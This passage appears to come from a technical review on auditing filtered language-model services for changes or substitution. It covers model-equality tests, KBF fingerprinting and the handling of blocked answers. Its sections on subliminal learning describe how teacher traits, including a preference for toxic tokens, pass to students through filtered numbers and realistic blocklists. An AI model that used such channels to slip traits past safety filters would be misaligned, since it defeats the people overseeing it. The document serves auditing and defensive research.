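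If two students start from the same weights, go through the same training and reliably come out different, the filtered numbers they trained on must have differed. By the data processing inequality, training cannot create a difference between two teachers that was not already in the data. Training on any numbers might change a model, so the comparison needs a control. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained control students on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction. The other students' internal activations shifted strongly towards the trait, but the control students' did not.

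This argument shows that a difference survives the filter, but the difference in any single answer may be tiny. Suppose someone who examined a trained student could tell which of two equally likely teachers it had learned from 95% of the time. The TV between the two training sets would then be at least 0.9. But the student learns from 10,000 answers, so by the previous section's formula for k answers, 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ, the TV for one answer could be as low as 0.00023.

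Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They searched for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce the filtered numbers. Their method first fits an instruction made of arbitrary numerical inputs, then has the model put it into words and keeps the wordings that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting wording named the teacher's favourite animal. Seven other search methods never named it, so an auditor using only those might have concluded that the filtered numbers contained no evidence of the trait.

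Hu and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted numbers it had not been fitted to. The average loss (lower is better) was 0.410 with the teacher's real instruction and 0.516 with the model's default one. If the instruction had not affected the filtered numbers, the two losses would have been about equal. This measurement requires the model's probabilities, so an auditor with black-box access could not repeat it on a commercial service.

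In these experiments, teacher and control are the same model with different instructions, so they are much more alike than assistants from two companies. But a filter that checks the format of a number list would not remove the digits that differ between them.

### The dispute over how students acquire the trait

Transfer usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model, so that both start from the same trained weights. Researchers disagree about why this is and about what happens during training. Blank and colleagues attribute the effect to a *steering vector*, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behaviour towards a trait when added to its internal activations. On their account, the teacher's instruction acts roughly like such a vector, and the student acquires a similar one by imitating the teacher's numbers. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote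 the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why the base model matters.

Nief and colleagues argue instead that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Transfer was strongest when the size of this addition, called its rank, was intermediate (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. The students that named a wolf 50.4% of the time under their training instruction did so only 12.9% of the time with no instruction. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether LoRA explains those results too.

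The two accounts are partly compatible, since Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training. A third paper, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), is harder to reconcile with them because it reports transfer even when all of the student's weights were trained. However, these students usually learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, which carry more information than finished text. Madl argues that the route depends on the trait, with a preference for a particular word passing through the model's output vocabulary, where words with similar representations tend to rise and fall in probability together, and a conditional behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false claims, passing mainly through the inner layers.

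Madl also found an exception to the shared-base condition. A teacher built on Pythia passed its preference for a word to a student built on RedPajama, a model that other developers had trained separately. The student gave the word an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.53 for a student that shared the teacher's base. Different models apparently learn similar relations between the words in their output vocabularies, which is enough to transmit the preference.

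The three accounts differ on how a student picks up the signal, but all are consistent with the filtered data carrying one. Nief and colleagues suggest that the student acquires the trait while adjusting to the teacher's distribution of digits, which presupposes that the distribution had changed. LoRA settings and steering vectors therefore matter to an auditor only in tests that involve training students, not in direct comparisons of filtered answers.

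The dispute does limit what an auditor may conclude when a student shows no visible change, because the data may still have differed. A change in the student does show that they differed. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's trait from some data sets that had no visible effect on students. When they changed the training, for instance by adjusting only the student's input representations of words, models that had shown no sign of subliminal learning began to show it. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors that correspond to no recognisable trait, and the students still acquired the vectors.

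### A test with a real word blocklist

Number lists are very different from the text that safety filters handle. Madl tested a more similar case, using a published blocklist of 403 offensive terms, 55 of which are single tokens. He trained teachers to favour a toxic token from the list, then trained students to match the teachers' next-token probabilities while leaving all 55 tokens out of the comparison. For all five toxic tokens he tested, the student's probability of producing the token rose by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000, although nothing in its training had rewarded that token directly.

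The signal passed through related tokens. A teacher that favours one word also changes the probabilities of words with similar representations, and the blocklist covered only one to five of the 40 nearest neighbours of each toxic token. Madl chose the five toxic tokens because the list left most of their neighbours uncovered, so the result shows that a realistic blocklist can leave a detectable difference, but not how often this happens.

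A broader list would have removed more. In a separate experiment with a harmless word, the student's probability of producing it was 0.49 when Madl left out only the word itself. The probability fell to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03 when he also left out its 5, 20 and 100 nearest neighbours. Leaving out the same number of random words of similar frequency had no effect. But the habit of agreeing with false claims survived when he left out as many as a thousand tokens associated with agreement or disagreement.

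In all of these tests, the blocklist was applied to the training comparison, not to finished text. The students had access to the teacher's probabilities for every remaining token, whereas an auditor sees only the words the model chose. Two further experiments indicate that finished text can also carry the difference, but sometimes much more faintly than the probabilities do. When Madl gave students only the teacher's single most likely token at each step, transfer of a word preference fell only from 0.55 to 0.51. But when students trained on number sequences written by the teacher, the probability of the teacher's favourite digit rose only from 0.00015 in the original model to 0.017.

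### Two versions of one model

Most audits compare a model with its successor, and these are harder to tell apart than assistants from rival companies. Sun and colleagues tested four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their classifier identified the right size 59.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. Accuracy at telling two sizes apart ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%, so average TV was at least about 0.26 for the closest pair. Modarres and colleagues report accuracies of 61% to 72% for pairs of Llama models.

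Whether two models can be told apart depends more on how they were trained than on their names. Sun and colleagues distinguished a Qwen model from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma, and told the results apart with 98.9% accuracy. When they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling those two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. Changes in sampling settings are much harder to detect, and accuracy never exceeded 60% when they compared answers from one model under two sampling methods.

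Small updates to a model may be very hard to detect. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned two models on mathematics problems with LoRA and then applied the learned change at strengths from 5% to 100%. Their classifier could distinguish the modified model from the original more easily as the strength increased. Neighbouring strengths were much harder to tell apart, and for Llama, the classifier's accuracy mostly stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. An auditor who compares each release only with the previous one could therefore miss gradual drift that a comparison with an older baseline would reveal.

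An auditor can compensate for modest accuracy on single answers by collecting many answers. If a classifier is right 61% of the time on each model's answers, a majority vote over 101 independent answers from one model is right about 99% of the time. At 52% accuracy per answer, the same reliability takes about 3,400 answers.

Telling two versions apart is also easier than naming them, and an auditor with answers from before and after an update does not need to name either. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked leading models to say which model had written a text, without giving them a list of candidates. The three best identified the right company for at least 97.5% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But the most accurate, Claude Fable 5.2, named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts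 by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company, and its success with older models suggests that it had not yet seen enough text by or about the new ones.

None of these experiments tested two close variants of a model behind the same safety filter. The rewriters changed every answer, but a typical safety filter leaves most answers unchanged, so on ordinary prompts it should remove less of the difference between the models than paraphrasing does. On risky prompts it may remove more, because it blocks the kinds of answer that safety training changes most. The accuracies above come largely from harmless, open-ended prompts, so they may not hold on prompts where the filter often intervenes.

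## Choosing prompts, a test and the number of samples

An auditor with a limited budget has to choose prompts first, because two models may differ only in answers that most prompts never produce. The test then depends on what access the service gives, and the number of samples depends on the prompts and the test.

### Prompts that reach a difference

*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) is about training models, but it contains a theorem that limits any attempt to tell two models apart by querying them. Suppose two models have the same next-token probabilities except after certain openings, where an opening is the first part of an answer, of any length. Let r be the probability that an answer to the prompt starts with one of those openings, which is the same for both models because they behave identically until they reach one. For a single query, the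 TV between what an auditor sees from the two models is at most r, because an answer that never reaches such an opening is equally likely from either model. For q queries, the TV is at most q × r.

Rege shows that this limit holds even if the service returns the full next-token distribution at every step, because those distributions cover only prefixes of the answer the model generated.

The limit disappears when the auditor can supply the opening of an answer and ask for the next token. Suppose two models differ only in the 20th token, and only after one particular sequence of 19 tokens, each of which the model picks with probability 0.5. An auditor who samples whole answers needs at least 175,000 queries to identify the model correctly two times out of three. Supplying openings lets the auditor work out the sequence one token at a time. If each step has ten wrong tokens with probability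 0.05 each, Rege's procedure recovers the whole sequence, including the token that differs, with 95% probability in 1,640 queries. Ordinary chat interfaces start each answer from the beginning, so the limit applies to them.

The limit is tighter when a filter replaces blocked answers with a uniform notice. For each model, take the probability that an answer reaches one of the differing openings and also passes the filter, and let v be the larger of the two probabilities. The TV for one filtered answer is at most v. Permitted answers that reach the openings contribute at most half the sum of the two probabilities, and the block notice contributes half their difference, so the total is at most v. This bound is derived from the formulas for block notices given earlier and is not a published theorem.

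For example, two models might differ only in how they state drug doses. They state a dose in 2% of answers to a general health question and in 90% of answers to a direct one. If the filter blocks three quarters of the answers that state a dose, v is 0.005 for the general question and 0.225 for the direct one. To identify the model two times out of three, the auditor needs at least 67 answers to the general question or at least 2 to the direct one. Without the filter, those minimums would be 17 and 1.

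If the filter blocks every answer that states a dose, v is zero and the direct question is useless. The auditor can then detect a difference only if the models also differ in harmless answers, which the filter lets through.

There is some evidence that changes to a model spread in this way. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of code and then tested it on an unrelated task, continuing passages from Wikipedia. Their test detected the change more than half the time, even after only 42 training steps. These models had no filter, but a safety filter would rarely block a continuation of a Wikipedia article. An auditor can therefore detect that a model has changed without getting harmful text past the filter, although a narrower change might not spread as far.

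### Broad and targeted prompts

Broad prompts cover ordinary use and catch changes the auditor did not anticipate. Targeted prompts focus on a suspected change, such as a new policy on medical advice. The split suggested here between broad and targeted prompts comes from the arithmetic of the Hellinger distance, not from a published rule.

If the auditor knew H² for each kind of prompt, it would be best to use only the kind with the larger value, because each answer would provide more evidence. Without that knowledge, the auditor can avoid choosing the wrong kind by dividing the samples equally between the two. This takes at most about twice as many answers as using only the better kind, plus a few more to allow for running two tests instead of one.

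A filter can change which prompts distinguish the models best. In the four-answer example, where the filter raised the number of samples needed 25-fold, H² fell from 0.0056 to 0.00022. Suppose that example describes the targeted prompts, and that broad prompts have an H² of 0.001 with or without the filter. A targeted answer is then worth more than five broad ones without the filter, but less than a quarter of a broad one with it. Auditors who plan from unfiltered experiments may therefore use too many targeted prompts.

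A pilot can help the auditor choose prompts. The auditor might spend a fifth of the budget on many prompts of both kinds, then the rest on the prompts that separated the models best. The final test should use only answers collected after the pilot, because some prompts will have looked promising by chance. If the models are identical and the auditor tests 20 prompts separately at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show a difference.

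The task matters as well as the topic. Gao and colleagues found more suspicious services with coding and general chat prompts than with Wikipedia passages, and suggest that prompts requiring knowledge are more sensitive to changes such as quantization. Newly written prompts also help, because a provider could recognise a well-known benchmark and treat it differently.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues propose a test that takes two sets of answers to the same prompts and checks whether answers within a set are more similar than answers from different sets. A function called a *kernel*, written k, scores how similar two answers are. They prefer a *Hamming kernel*, which counts the positions at which the two answers have the same token. They pad short answers with a special token so that all answers have the same length.

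The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) on one prompt is

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E means the average, y and y′ are answers from the first model, and z and z′ are answers from the second. If the models are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With several prompts, the test compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the results.

Suppose the old model writes "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", the new model writes "a dog sat" and "a dog ran", and each word is one token. Each model's two answers match each other at two positions. The four pairs with one answer from each model match at 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, which averages 0.5. The estimated MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

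To see whether 3 is unusually large, the auditor recalculates the value for every other way of dividing the four answers into pairs. There are only two, and they give 0 and −3. The original division has the largest of the three values, so the p-value is 1/3, which is no evidence of a difference. With ten answers from each model, there would be 92,378 possible divisions, so the p-value could be far below 0.05.

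The division that gives −3 also exposes a weakness of the Hamming kernel. It pairs "the cat sat" with "a dog ran" and "the cat ran" with "a dog sat". Suppose one model gives the two answers in the first pair with equal probability, and another model does the same with the second pair. The models never give the same answer, so TV is 1, but the true MMD is zero because each word is equally common at each position in both models. The kernel cannot detect a difference that is only in how words combine. A kernel that compares whole answers for an exact match would detect it, but would need many more samples because long answers almost never repeat exactly. Gao and colleagues accept the weakness because common changes to a model usually alter which tokens appear at each position.

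The main simulations used sets of 25 Wikipedia prompts, with answers of up to 50 tokens and an average of ten answers per prompt from each side. Across five models, the test detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark added to text by the provider) with a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level. It was much less able to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. When one model replaced another, power was 100% except for pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

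They then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Providers commonly run models at either full or 16-bit precision, so the test flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both versions. It flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's services failed. The MMD between its version of Llama-3 8B and Meta's was 0.03, about as large as that between Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. All of Together.ai's services passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together.ai, which the paper discloses.

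A filter affects this test in two ways. Block notices match each other at every position, so a difference in block rates adds only the square of that difference to the MMD. On a scale where identical answers score 1, block rates of 10% and 20% add about 0.01. Comparing the two rates separately is usually more sensitive. A filter that inserts a warning at the start of some answers also shifts every later token's position, which can hide matches between answers that are otherwise alike.

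### Failures on quantized models and honest servers

The method did worse when Cai and colleagues tested it on substitutions that a provider might actually make. When they replaced a smaller model with a version quantized to 8-bit integers, power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate expected by chance at the 5% level. Power was higher for larger models, but it fell to about chance when only 20% of the answers came from the quantized version.

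Both studies used 25 Wikipedia prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens, but two differences may explain the gap between 77.4% and less than 20%. The 77.4% is a median over several models and several kinds of change, including watermarking and stronger quantization, so the figure for some cases could be much lower. Cai and colleagues also computed p-values by reshuffling, which can have less power than simulating new sets from the original model. Neither difference shows that the test is reliable for 8-bit versions of small models.

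Cai and colleagues tried a different method, which did no better. They trained classifiers to distinguish each of four models from its 8-bit version, using 10,000 training answers from each version. Accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. The classifiers in the previous section successfully distinguished different models and models with different training, and these differences change the text far more than lower precision does.

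The result for partial substitution is weak because the MMD is a squared distance. If a fraction w of answers comes from a substitute, the average features of the mixture move only a fraction w of the way towards the substitute's, so the MMD shrinks to w² of its value under full substitution. At w = 0.2, it is only 4% of that value, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers for the same power.

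The study also found that the MMD between two copies of the same model could be large even when one came from a reputable provider. Cai and colleagues then switched off random sampling, so that the model always produced its most likely token, and sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of two models. The outputs never matched exactly. A tiny numerical difference between servers can change one token and then everything after it.

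The test can miss real changes, and it can also flag differences that don't come from the model. Later tests tend to address one of these problems or the other.

### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, addresses missed changes. It requires a trusted local copy of the model, which the auditor can run and whose token probabilities the auditor can read. The procedure has four steps:

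1. The auditor sends each prompt to the service once and has the local copy answer it many times.
2. The local copy scores every answer. For each token, the score uses its rank in the local model's list of likely next tokens, so an answer full of unexpected words scores differently from a predictable one.
3. The auditor finds the fraction of local answers that score below the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
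4. After many prompts, the auditor checks whether these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is another draw from the distribution that produced the local answers. It is equally likely to take any place in the ordering, so the fractions are uniform. A different model tends to produce fractions that cluster. For instance, if 65 of 100 fractions were above one half, that would be three standard deviations above the 50 expected from the same model. The paper tests for uniformity with the Cramér–von Mises test, which uses the whole distribution of fractions instead of only the number above one half.

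The token scores use information that a text comparison ignores, and taking one answer per prompt lets the auditor cover many prompts. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) say in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that the test detects differences better than Model Equality Testing, but that its theoretical analysis depends on assumptions about how the ranks behave. The test can't be used directly on a closed model, because no outsider has a local copy, and it does not solve the problem of honest servers that differ.

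A filter can also cause a false alarm here, because the local answers are unfiltered. Suppose a filter blocks the 10% of answers with the highest scores. Even if the provider is honest, the remaining fractions run from 0 to 0.9 and average 0.45 instead of 0.5. With 400 permitted answers, that average is about 3.5 standard deviations below the expected value, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had changed.

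An auditor who has a copy of the filter can apply it to the local answers too. Without a copy, the auditor can compare the fractions from before and after a suspected change, which works as long as the filter stays fixed.

### Registered answers to obscure questions

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) address the problem of honest servers in *KBF*. Their method, Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, compares answers to obscure factual questions with answers the auditor registered in advance. They designed it to check resellers that claim to pass requests on to a well-known model.

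Nearly all models answer easy questions alike, and even a single model answers very obscure questions inconsistently. Questions between these extremes can distinguish models, because one model answers them consistently while others answer differently. In a comparison of four models, each repeated its own registered answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the others gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time. A wrong answer is as useful as a right one, because the test measures agreement rather than accuracy.

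The auditor first asks the official model for obscure numerical facts and turns them into short questions. The official model then answers each question several times under different instructions and sampling settings, and the auditor keeps only the questions that always get the same answer. If necessary, the auditor also discards questions that a cheap model answers the same way.

Next, the auditor asks the official model the surviving questions again and counts how often its answers differ from the registered ones. From this count, the auditor calculates p₀, a high estimate of the official model's disagreement rate (the one-sided 99% upper confidence bound). The auditor then puts the same questions to the suspect service and counts disagreements. The test flags the service as running a different model if the probability of at least that many disagreements is below 5% under a binomial distribution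 with rate p₀.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 681 questions, and the model's answers disagreed with its registered answers 4.3% of the time. That makes p₀ about 6.4%, so a service would fail with about 56 disagreements, or 8.2%. In their audits of resellers, one service passed with a disagreement rate of 4.3%, another failed with 19.7%, and a third was close to the threshold at 8.2%.

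Across 16 commercial models, the test detected all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Those 16 comparisons alone cannot rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, but another 28 with newer models also produced no false alarms. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67. Preparing the questions cost another $7.07 in total for six models.

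Fang and colleagues also compared methods under six combinations of role instructions, temperature and retrieved documents that an honest service might use. In 30 comparisons of a model with itself, Model Equality Testing reported a difference 29 times, while KBF never did. Both methods detected all 60 real substitutions. Fang and colleagues developed KBF and adapted the other methods to the task themselves, but their result agrees with what Cai and colleagues saw.

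Those 29 results are errors only if the auditor counts services with different instructions as the same. Model Equality Testing is designed to detect any change in the answers, so it is the wrong test for an auditor who wants to know only whether the underlying model is the same. KBF tolerates changes in instructions and temperature because it tests only facts that the model recalls consistently.

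KBF partly solves the problem of partial substitution. In simulations that replayed recorded answers over two rounds of questions, it detected a mixture 95% of the time once a much cheaper model supplied 15% to 34% of the answers, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes of similar quality, that share had to reach 22% to 55%. All 155 substitutions involved a different model, so they don't show whether KBF would detect a lower-precision copy of the same model.

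A safety filter will rarely block a question about an obscure number, so KBF should work almost as well behind one. But KBF may miss a change that matters for safety, because fine-tuning can make a model more willing to give dangerous advice without altering the facts it recalls. KBF also excludes missing and unreadable answers from the disagreement rate, so an auditor has to check whether the missing answers differ between models.

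### Estimating the size of a difference

The tests above detect whether a difference exists. Price and colleagues instead estimate TV to within a chosen error ε for answers of n tokens. The number of queries needed depends on what the auditor can request from the model.

With *prefix logit access*, the auditor can supply any opening and read the probabilities of every possible next token. Let P and Q be the two models' distributions. The auditor draws an answer y from P, multiplies its next-token probabilities to obtain P(y), and does the same under Q. The auditor then computes

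R = max(0, 1 − Q(y)/P(y))

and averages R over many answers. The average converges to TV because P(y) × R equals P(y) − Q(y) whenever P is larger and zero otherwise. In the four-answer example, answer 1 has R = 0.033, answer 3 has R = 0.667, and the other two have R = 0. Weighted by the probabilities 0.60 and 0.03, these give 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, the TV found earlier.

Since R always lies between 0 and 1, the number of answers needed depends only on the desired precision. About 150 answers are enough to get within 0.1 of the true TV with 90% probability, however long the answers are. But each answer requires queries at every token, so the total number of queries grows as n/ε². Price and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

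With *prefix sampling access*, the auditor can supply an opening but receives only one sampled next token. The auditor must therefore estimate each probability by repeated sampling, and the errors multiply along the answer. The method needs about n²K/ε² queries, where K is the largest number of tokens that can follow any opening. For n = 100, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is about 20 million queries, compared with 10,000 when the service returns probabilities. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms; including the constants raises the 10,000 to about 45,000 for 90% confidence. The best known lower limit on the number of queries for sampling access has n in place of n², so a method that needs fewer queries may exist.

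Many filtered chat services do not allow even prefix sampling, because they return a complete answer and do not let the user choose its opening. With complete answers alone, detecting a difference can take impractically many samples in the worst case. Price and colleagues cite a result that even checking whether a distribution over n-bit strings matches a known one can take a number of samples proportional to 2^(n/2), or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100. Tests such as Model Equality Testing work with a few hundred answers because real models tend to differ in simpler ways. A negative result from such a test therefore cannot rule out every possible difference.

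Some services return probabilities for the tokens that the model chose. Cai and colleagues listed OpenAI and DeepSeek as returning up to 20 candidates per position in March 2025, and Anthropic as returning none. These probabilities are not enough for the estimator, which also needs the probability that the second model would write the first model's answer.

An auditor who does have the probabilities can adapt the method to a filter that replaces blocked answers with a notice. Permitted answers keep their original probabilities under such a filter. The auditor therefore averages R over all answers from P, counting R as zero for blocked answers, and adds P's block rate minus Q's if that difference is positive. This follows from the definition of TV. In the four-answer example, the permitted answers contribute 0.02 and the equal block rates add nothing, which matches the filtered TV of 0.02.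 The provider has to supply the probabilities from before the filter acts.

### Why a censored word makes KL infinite

Many developers measure KL divergence instead of TV because they can add it up token by token. Price and colleagues point out that censoring even one word can make the KL divergence infinite. Suppose a model uses a certain swear word in 0.1% of its answers, and a filter makes it try again whenever it does. The TV between the filtered and unfiltered answers is 0.001. But the KL divergence from the unfiltered answers to the filtered ones is infinite, because an answer containing the word could not have come through the filter. In the other direction, the KL divergence is about 0.001.

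When an auditor compares a filtered service with an unfiltered local copy, or when the word list changes between rounds, KL mostly reflects the filter, however rare the filtered word is. Comparing two models behind the same fixed filter avoids this problem because the filter removes the word from both models' answers.

### The noise floor

Two servers that run the same weights can produce substantially different distributions. Price and colleagues compared vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, with identical weights of the small open model Qwen3-0.6B. For 500-token answers to one story prompt, TV was 0.586, so someone who knew both distributions could identify the program from a single answer 79% of the time. The difference at each token was small, but it accumulated over the answer. About half of the TV came from answers containing a token that one program would never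 choose at that point, because each program sampled only from its 20 most likely tokens and the two lists differed slightly.

The estimate also depended on batch size. When the researchers recomputed the probabilities of the same answers, it fell to 0.363 in batches of 256 and 0.423 in batches of 1,024. SGLang has a function that scores a finished answer in one call, but it gave biased results, assigning zero probability to 37% of the answers that SGLang had just written. The researchers instead made SGLang generate each answer again, token by token, and recorded the probabilities during generation.

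To measure the noise floor, Price and colleagues query the same system repeatedly and estimate the TV between it and an independent copy of itself. Random errors in the reported probabilities make this estimate positive, but it falls towards zero as they average more queries. If the estimate for two systems falls in the same way, the systems are effectively the same. If it levels off above the floor, the systems differ. The serving software may still be the cause, so an auditor needs a baseline that includes ordinary changes in software and load.

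Noise in the reported probabilities does not always add many queries. If σ is the typical relative error in a probability, the method needs about (n + n²σ²)/ε² queries. The largest σ measured in the comparison of the two programs was 0.019, which raises the number of queries by about 4% at n = 100 and about 70% at n = 2,000.

An auditor who sees only text can build a similar baseline from the old model's answers. For example, the auditor can collect a reference round and 19 further rounds before the suspected change, on different days and at different hours. The auditor then collects one more round after the change and computes the MMD between the reference round and each of the other 20. If nothing has changed and the rounds vary independently, the newest round has a 1 in 20 chance of giving the largest value. Unlike reshuffling answers from just two rounds, this check allows for variation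 between servers.

### Setting the number of samples

The number of samples depends on the smallest difference that the auditor wants to detect. For a comparison of two rates, p and q, at the 5% level with 80% power, a standard approximation is

answers from each model ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

This gives the earlier figure of about 200 for block rates of 10% and 20%, but about 3,800 for 10% and 12%.

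There is no simple formula of this kind for the MMD, so Gao and colleagues estimated power by simulating 100 audits and counting how many detected the change. An auditor can do the same with pilot data, for example by replacing 20% of one model's answers with another model's and checking how often the test detects the change. The pilot answers should come through the filter, because estimates from unfiltered answers may greatly overstate the power for prompts on which the filter often acts.

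Repeated audits need a stricter threshold, because an auditor who tests a service every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. Gao and colleagues used three sets of prompts, so they divided the significance level by three in their overall count. The auditor also has to decide what counts as one independent observation. Fang and colleagues send up to ten questions in one request. A single model answers all of them, so they treat each request as one observation when they test for partial substitution.

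### Choosing between the tests

None of the experiments described above measured the effect of a known output filter on the test. Some of the commercial services in the audits may have had filters, but the results do not separate a filter's effect from the model's. The filter effects in the table below are therefore predictions based on how each test works.

An auditor can check a test's false alarm rate and power before relying on it. On a service such as Azure, which applies one filtering system to many models, a customer can compare a model with itself to measure false alarms, then compare two models known to differ to measure power. Both comparisons should use the prompts planned for the audit and the same filter settings.

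If the auditor sees only text and has no local copy of the model, Model Equality Testing is a reasonable general choice, provided the auditor keeps instructions and settings fixed and measures the noise floor. KBF is better for checking only whether a service has substituted a different model. For an open model, the rank-based test is better at detecting small changes. None of the three sets a tolerance for changes in a particular behaviour, which requires a test designed for that behaviour.

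| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it detects | Likely effect of a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text answers from both sides | About 250 answers from each side, under $1 per audit in 2024 | Many changes in wording, but it can miss light quantization and partial substitution | Loses differences inside blocked answers, and inserted text disrupts the matching of positions |
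| Rank-based uniformity test | One text answer per prompt, plus a local copy with token probabilities | Few queries to the service, but many local answers | Smaller changes to an open model | May flag an honest service unless the auditor filters the local answers too or compares two filtered rounds |
| KBF | Text answers from the official model and the suspect service | 105 to 681 questions per model, at most about $0.67 per audit after preparation | Substitution of a different model | Small on factual questions, but it may miss changes in risky behaviour |
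| TV estimation from samples | Ability to supply an opening and sample the next token | About n²K/ε² queries | The size of any difference in the distribution | Often impossible, because many filtered chat services do not accept openings |
| TV estimation from probabilities | Ability to supply an opening and read next-token probabilities | About n/ε² queries | The size of any difference in the distribution | Works with block notices if the provider supplies probabilities from before filtering |

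## Counting blocked and refused outputs

Every test in the previous section compares sets of answers, so an auditor has to decide how to treat blocked answers. Many researchers drop them, which is safe for some questions but misleading for others.

### Why the remaining answers are a biased sample

Statisticians classify missing data by its cause. *Missing at Random or Not* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definitions. Data are *missing completely at random* if the cause is unrelated to any of the variables, as when a network fault loses some answers. They are *missing at random* if the cause depends only on things the researcher can observe, such as the prompt. They are *missing not at random* if the cause depends on the missing values themselves. An output filter makes data missing not at random by design, because it blocks answers based on their content. The answers that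 pass therefore contain less of what the filter blocks, and less of anything that tends to accompany it, than the model's full output.

Dropping the inputs that a model declines to answer can cause a large bias. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) includes a simulation of two classifiers that may decline to answer. They would have been right 86% and 74% of the time if they had answered everything. On the inputs they did answer, they were right 86% and 81% of the time, so dropping the rest shrank the gap from 12 points to 5.

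Choe and colleagues also developed a method for estimating the full scores, but it needs two conditions that an output filter usually breaks. First, scores must be missing at random given the input, whereas an output filter reacts to the answer as well as the prompt. Second, every input must have some chance of a visible answer, but a filter with a fixed threshold always blocks certain answers.

The auditor cannot measure the bias from the passed answers alone. *An integrated approach to test for missing not at random* (Noonan, Adediran and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers can test for it once they recover some of the missing records. Duan and colleagues propose a test that needs no recovered records, but it requires a variable that is related to the missing quantity and has no separate influence on whether it is missing. Such a variable is hard to find here because the filter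 reads the whole answer, so almost anything that changes the trait of interest may also change the risk score in some other way.

Including refusals and scoring them like ordinary text can also mislead. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. One model, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 times for North Koreans and 20 of 60 times for Americans. Dropping the refusals hid this disparity. Including them hid it further on one word list, which scored refusals as free of bias, so the measured ratio of bias against North Koreans to bias against Americans fell from 2.16 to 1.95. On another list the ratio rose, but only because the list contains "can" and the software had split "can't" in two. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate separately, alongside the results for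 completed answers.

### Three treatments of one example

Suppose an auditor sends the same 1,000 prompts to Model A and Model B behind one fixed filter and looks for a trait in the answers, such as advice to take a particular drug. The filter blocks 60 of Model A's answers, and the trait appears in 100 of the 940 that pass. It blocks 40 of Model B's answers, and the trait appears in 150 of the 960 that pass.

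| Treatment | Model A | Model B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop blocked answers | Trait in 10.6% | Trait in 15.6% | How common is the trait in the answers that users read? |
| Count "blocked" as an outcome | 6% blocked, 10% trait, 84% neither | 4% blocked, 15% trait, 81% neither | Do the two deployed systems give users different results? |
| Bound the blocked answers | Trait in 10.0–16.0% | Trait in 15.0–19.0% | How often does the underlying model write the trait? |

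The rates among passed answers differ by 3.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.001), so users who get an answer see the trait more often with Model B. Because the filter is fixed, this difference is evidence that the underlying models differ. However, it isn't evidence that Model B produces the trait more often before filtering, because including the blocked answers could reverse the order.

The block rates differ by 2.05 standard errors (p ≈ 0.04). This too suggests that the models are different, and that Model A produces more of the content the filter targets. But the evidence is weak, because an auditor who tests both the trait and the block rate should halve the significance threshold to 0.025, and the difference in block rates would then not be significant. A single chi-squared test on all three outcomes avoids the double testing and gives p ≈ 0.0007. Comparing block rates also requires many answers.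 If the true rates are 6% and 4%, 1,000 answers from each model give only about a 54% chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance requires about 1,900 from each.

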